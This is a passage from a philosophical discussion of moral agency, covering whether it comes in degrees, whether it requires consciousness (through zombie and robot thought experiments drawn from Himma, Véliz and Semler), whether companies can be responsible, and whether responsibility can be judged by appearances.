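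A weaker requirement avoids this result. Perhaps a moral agent needn't care about somebody's suffering but must be *able* to count it as a reason, whether out of sympathy or in some less emotional way. The ordinary callous person is able to do this but doesn't. If some psychopath really can't, he differs from the callous person, and explaining the rules to him again won't help. This is close to what Gudmunsen requires. It also explains why both readings of the psychopath are tempting, since we can rarely tell from the outside whether someone is unable to count suffering as a reason or unwilling to.

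### Whether moral agency comes in degrees

If understanding grows by degrees, moral agency might seem to do so as well. We can describe a young child as having some duties and not others, which is less odd than calling her a fraction of a moral agent. She may have a duty not to hit her brother because she understands enough about hitting, but not yet understand enough about secrets, debts or contracts to have duties about those. She acquires these further duties as she learns what secrets, debts and contracts involve.

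How much blame someone can deserve for breaking a duty also varies, for partly different reasons. A tired four-year-old and a tired forty-year-old may both know that they shouldn't hit, but the child has had less practice in stopping herself. So the range of someone's duties and the amount of blame they can deserve can both grow, but not necessarily together.

This makes the dispute about whether children are moral agents less stark. Cabezas thinks they are, and can point to what a four-year-old understands about hitting. Gudmunsen thinks they become moral agents at a certain point, and can point to all that the same child doesn't understand. If we need a single term for the child's status, it seems reasonable to call her a moral agent once she has any duties at all, though a very limited one.

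A single scale would also mislead us about psychopaths. Newen and colleagues argue for describing each animal species' empathy with a profile rather than ranking species by how much empathy they have. The profile's dimensions include how well the species registers another's feelings, situation and thoughts, and how flexibly it responds. They note that psychopaths are good at taking another person's perspective, which doesn't fit a model in which this skill depends on shared feeling. Moral understanding seems to need a profile too. The swindler knows far more than the child about what will hurt the widow and why people call it wrong, but the child may more readily change what she does when she sees somebody cry.

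Moral agency comes in degrees, but rats don't have even a small degree of it. A child's first duty may be very small, but she has it because she can see, however dimly, that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. An animal that has no such thought isn't bound by morality at all, however strong its sympathy, just as a parrot isn't bound by promises, however many words it can say.

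## Whether moral agents must be conscious

A rat may feel distress at its cagemate's trouble without understanding that anything is morally wrong. Philosophers also imagine the reverse, a being that understands morality but has no conscious experiences. Suppose such a being, which philosophers call a zombie, sells a woman a car. It knows the brakes are failing but keeps quiet to get a better price, and she breaks her leg in a crash. Afterwards it can explain why it should have told her. We would blame a human seller who did this, but it is less clear whether we could fairly blame the zombie, or whether it even had a duty to tell her.

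### Himma's argument

Himma has two arguments for thinking that a moral agent must be conscious. One is about accountability:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. A being is accountable only if it makes sense to praise, blame, reward or punish it.
3. These responses make sense only towards a being that can have conscious states such as pride, shame or suffering.
4. So only conscious beings are moral agents.

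The other argument is that the two capacities require consciousness. Choosing freely involves deliberating, and knowing right from wrong involves understanding. If deliberating and understanding are both conscious activities, as Himma believes, the zombie has neither capacity and isn't a moral agent, whatever we think about punishment.

The third premise of the first argument is plausible because we expect praise to be pleasant and punishment to be unpleasant. According to Coeckelbergh, Himma says in the 2007 version of his paper that punishment requires being able to produce "an unpleasant mental state". But pride and shame can't both be necessary. A swindler who has never felt ashamed may still be a moral agent, and he can hate being in prison. The premise is safer if it requires only that a being can suffer in some way.

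Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, defends a similar view, starting from P. F. Strawson's account of resentment and gratitude. We might tell a zombie "good job" to encourage it, much as people talk to their cars, but Madva finds it absurd to wholeheartedly praise something we are certain can't feel anything. It is also hard to see how such a being could *deserve* praise. Madva adds that a zombie couldn't properly blame us either, because it wouldn't feel any resentment even if it shouted that it would never forgive us.

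Madva argues against Neil Levy, who thinks that responsibility requires access consciousness but not experience. Levy argues that zombies can do everything we can do, including deliberating and controlling themselves. We can do whatever it takes to be responsible, so zombies can too. Madva objects that this assumes what Levy needs to prove. If being responsible involves feeling guilt or gratitude, zombies can't do everything we can do. The objection is fair, but a follower of Levy could make it against Himma's third premise, which assumes that responsibility has to do with feeling. Madva admits that it is hard to find a starting point that both sides would accept. It may be easier to make progress by asking what a being without feelings would be unable to do.

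### Véliz on moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they lack *sentience*, which includes at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie would donate to charity, betray its friends and protect the weak as people do, but would feel no guilt, sympathy or joy. It could do a great deal of good or harm, but that would not make it a moral agent, since a hurricane can do the same.

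Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain. When people think about what to do, they imagine how others will feel. They may flinch at the thought of hurting someone, and this helps guide and motivate them. For a being that feels nothing, a value would be only an item on a list, perhaps with a number for its importance. Véliz concludes that such a being can't value anything and therefore can't act for moral reasons.

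Véliz thinks people can sympathise with someone without having had the same experience. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, as long as they have some idea of what pain is like.

Véliz also argues that nobody can persuade a program to give up its goal, so a killer robot couldn't think about the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist. She adds that a programmer's rules can only approximate morality. A program with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and the rule could still fail in a new case, no matter how many exceptions the programmer added.

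These may be good arguments about many programs, but they don't apply to the zombie that sold the car. It behaves as a human being would, so it might well become a pacifist, and it would know not to refuse a child a vaccine. If it isn't a moral agent, the only reason must be that it doesn't feel anything.

### Acting and having moral concepts

Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could still act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and that these capacities would be enough to make it a moral agent.

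The argument about action starts from the mental states that cause acts. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she takes her passport when she goes to Zurich. Having this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and wanting it needn't feel like anything either. If beliefs and desires can cause acts without being felt, acting doesn't seem to require feeling.

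One could object that Thea wants the marker only because she wants to share her knowledge, and that she wants to share it because that is satisfying. Semler replies that even if sharing satisfies her, the satisfaction comes later and isn't part of the desire. A more serious objection is that Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so the examples show only that a conscious person can have unfelt beliefs and desires. They don't show that a being with no experiences could have any. But Semler can add that the leading theories of belief don't mention experience. They require internal representations, a certain pattern of behaviour, or states that play the right causal role, so anyone who thinks only conscious beings can have beliefs needs a different theory.

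In Semler's example, a woman who has never touched sandpaper can have the concept of it if she knows that it is rough. Similarly, a robot could have a concept of pain by knowing that people in pain want the pain to stop, that it is bad to cause pain, and how pain affects behaviour, without knowing how pain feels. We already rely on this kind of concept when we think about other people's pain.

Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "wrong" without moral emotions, and compares it with "red". A blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp the connection between a colour and a mood, because it depends on how the colour looks. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even why. In any case, she has the concept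 of red, even if her grasp of it is incomplete. That seems right. If she touched a car and reported that it was red, we would have no reason to doubt that she knew what she was saying.

### Responding to reasons and understanding them

For Semler, responding to moral reasons involves noticing morally relevant facts, counting them as reasons, and being able to decide differently when the reasons change. Suppose the robot has to divide some money between two people. If it learns that one of them has stolen from the other, it may divide the money differently. It can learn this from a written report without feeling anything.

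Véliz thinks that an agent can respond to reasons only if it can feel their pull. Semler answers that people sometimes follow their reasoning without feeling any pull, and sometimes ought to resist a feeling that pulls the wrong way, such as fear or self-interest. If we learned that someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we wouldn't conclude that she had failed to respond to reasons.

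This also seems a good answer to the example of the woman's foot. Suppose the zombie would move for anyone it was hurting, but would not move if the woman only wanted to see whether it would obey. Then it is responding to the fact that it is hurting her. It may not understand why that fact matters, but that is a separate question.

Understanding is a harder case for Semler. The six abilities that Alison Hills describes, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong, don't obviously require feeling. Semler also gives examples of people who understand things they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. And someone who has sometimes been sad shouldn't assume that this is why they understand what a depressed person is going through.

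Véliz can reply that all these people have felt something. Perhaps one must have felt some pain to understand other people's, but a little is enough. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. But Semler thinks the other side must explain why a little experience would make so much difference.

One possible explanation is that a being that had never felt anything would have to take other people's word that pain is bad, much as the seller took his sister's word that he should mention the brakes. The zombie can work out that bad brakes cause crashes and that crashes cause pain, but it has to rely on what other people say about pain.

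This is the strongest argument for a consciousness requirement, but it doesn't show that the zombie had no duty. Unlike the man who relies on his sister, the zombie can work out for itself that it also shouldn't sell a ladder with a cracked rung. Its silence was wrong partly because of pain, but also because it kept the buyer from deciding for herself whether to take the risk. It isn't obvious that one must have felt something to see what is wrong with that. So even if the zombie understands less than we do, it may understand enough to have a duty to tell her.

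### Caring without feeling

Someone can understand why an act is wrong and have no inclination to avoid it. Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't move us to act morally and that we also need feelings. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs some source of motivation but thinks an unfelt desire would be enough. People don't help others only to feel good, and a robot could likewise want others to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them wouldn't give it any pleasure.

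Véliz would say that a being that wants things without feeling anything doesn't care about them. That may be true, but if a moral agent only needs to be able to count someone's suffering as a reason, a being that steadily wants people not to suffer meets that requirement even if it feels nothing.

A critic might still object that this isn't true moral agency, because only conscious acts make someone a genuine source of moral action. Semler replies that this might exclude many things that people do without being conscious of doing them. But the critic can say that those people still have the *capacity* for conscious action. Semler's reply therefore doesn't refute the critic, but the critic still has to explain why that capacity matters if a being without it can do the right thing for the right reason.

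Semler accepts that the argument won't convince philosophers who think emotions are central to responsibility. The two sides can agree about nearly everything the robot can do and still disagree about whether it is responsible for what it does.

### Punishment that cannot hurt

Semler grants that praising the robot would be pointless if the purpose of praise is to make it happy. But if the robot helped a stranger because that was the right thing to do, Semler thinks it would still be *praiseworthy*. Similarly, it could be blameworthy even if blaming it had no effect.

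Although the zombie that sold the car feels nothing, it can meet many of the demands we make of a wrongdoer. It can answer when the buyer asks why it didn't tell her about the brakes, and it can pay her compensation if she asks for it. She can also judge that it treated her badly and warn her friends not to buy from it.

Suppose a court sends the zombie to prison for a year. Véliz calls the punishment of robots "mere staging", because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values freedom. Semler could reply that the zombie wants to be out selling cars, so prison would frustrate its desires. But the zombie wouldn't feel frustrated or bored, or miss anyone, so it is doubtful that prison would be bad for it in the way that matters to punishment. If punishing someone means making them suffer for what they did, nobody can punish the zombie.

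The zombie may still be to blame even if it can't be punished. A murderer who dies before his trial can't be punished either, but he is no less to blame for the murder. Himma could fairly answer that the murderer, unlike the zombie, was at least the kind of being that can suffer. But this answer helps Himma only if being accountable includes deserving to suffer. If being accountable means only that others may fairly demand an explanation and an attempt to put things right, the zombie is accountable and Himma's second premise is too strong.

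This doesn't remove every worry about agents that can't suffer. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley describes an objection to military robots that Robert Sparrow has developed most fully. If a sophisticated robot did terrible harm, perhaps nobody would be morally responsible, and so there would be nobody to punish. Calling the robot a moral agent wouldn't fully answer this objection if its victims wanted somebody to suffer. Véliz and Johnson also fear that the people who designed and deployed the robot would escape blame, but a reckless designer would still be to blame even if the robot were responsible too.

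In the thesis, Semler accepts that an agent without consciousness couldn't play every role in the moral community. For example, if forgiving someone means giving up resentment, the zombie can't forgive anyone. And if only beings with feelings are moral patients, the zombie's customers couldn't wrong it, even though it would have a duty to be honest with them.

### Companies

We don't have to imagine zombies to find a possible moral agent without feelings, because we already blame companies. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a definition that draws on his work with Philip Pettit. Something is an intentional agent if it:

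1. has states that represent how things are, as beliefs do;
2. has states that represent how it would like things to be, as desires do;
3. can act on its surroundings to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

A man who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen meets these conditions when he goes to get it. A company seems to meet them when it wants a larger market share, believes customers would like a cheaper product and starts to make one. List argues that this is more than a metaphor. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it has that property. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing.

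List doesn't think every intentional agent is a moral agent, but he holds that a company can be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. A company's judgement can differ from that of most of its directors, so blaming the company may not be only a way of blaming the people in it. Suppose three directors vote on a new toy, and the company's rule is to sell it if a majority thinks the materials are safe and a majority thinks the design is safe.

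| | Are the materials safe? | Is the design safe? | Is the toy safe to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company sells the toy although two of its three directors think it is unsafe. If a child is hurt, it seems natural to say the company made a bad decision, even if each director voted honestly. The directors may also be to blame, for adopting a foolish rule or for not objecting to the result.

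If the company is responsible and has no feelings of its own, then a moral agent needn't be conscious. But the company's members are conscious. Its directors know what pain is like and can feel ashamed of what the company has done. Semler recognises that consciousness may therefore be necessary for corporate agency, and doesn't rest the argument on companies.

The reply works better for Véliz than for Himma. Véliz argues that moral understanding depends on having felt something. A company can draw on what its members have felt. But Himma argues that the being we hold accountable must itself be able to feel our response. If a court fines the company, the people who feel it may be shareholders who had never heard of the toy and don't deserve to suffer for it. To count the company as a moral agent, Himma would have to say that having some conscious members is enough, even if those members are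 not to blame. It seems simpler to say that the company owes the child's parents an explanation and compensation, regardless of who feels bad about it.

### Going by appearance

If only conscious beings are moral agents, we need some way to tell which beings are conscious. Coeckelbergh quotes Himma, who admits that philosophers haven't even worked out how to justify our belief that other people are conscious. Coeckelbergh proposes that we go by appearances instead. He points out that we already do this with each other, since a court can't observe a defendant's mind and has to rely on how the defendant seems and what he did.

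Coeckelbergh calls moral agency and responsibility ascribed on this basis *virtual*. If a robot appeared to be free, rational and morally sensitive, we would be justified in holding it virtually responsible, whatever was going on inside it. In 2009 he thought that neither pets nor the robots of the time appeared to be moral agents. Virtual responsibility would call only for virtual punishment, in which the robot appeared to suffer but did not. This might satisfy people's wish for revenge without hurting anybody, but he worries that it would make society less humane.

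But appearances can mislead. A defendant who fakes psychosis well enough may appear exempt from blame, but when the truth comes out, we say that the jury made a mistake, not that he was exempt until he was caught. Coeckelbergh allows that some impressions are more adequate than others, but it is hard to see what could make them so except that they fit the facts better. We rely on appearances because they are evidence of what someone is like, and they may be poor evidence about a robot designed to look ashamed.

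Gudmunsen considers the argument that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because we can't know whether other beings are conscious, yet we are competent at saying which of them are moral agents. In a footnote to the 2009 paper, Himma had answered that we need to know who is conscious to *identify* moral agents, but that this doesn't affect what a moral agent is.

Gudmunsen accepts that we know other people are conscious, since they are so much like us, and so limits the argument to non-humans. To answer Himma, Gudmunsen imagines a planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O and half is a different substance, and where nobody could ever tell the two apart. The word "water" there would surely refer to both. Gudmunsen concludes that "moral agent" likewise can't depend on a difference we are unable to detect.

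The comparison doesn't seem close enough. On the imagined planet, people learn the word from samples of both liquids. We learn what a moral agent is from adult human beings, who are all conscious, so the term might refer to something that only conscious beings have. Besides, a rule can depend on facts that nobody will ever discover. A will may be invalid because the woman who signed it was confused that day, even if everyone who saw her has since died.

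So Himma's requirement could be correct even if we could never apply it to machines. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a machine is sentient, and remarks that we can't prove rocks aren't sentient either. This burden is reasonable when we are deciding what to believe. But when we are deciding whether to punish a machine, we should be more careful if we have some real reason to think it might suffer, because we could be hurting something that doesn't deserve it. Asking for compensation carries less of this risk, so the woman with the broken leg can send the seller her hospital bill without first finding out whether it feels anything.
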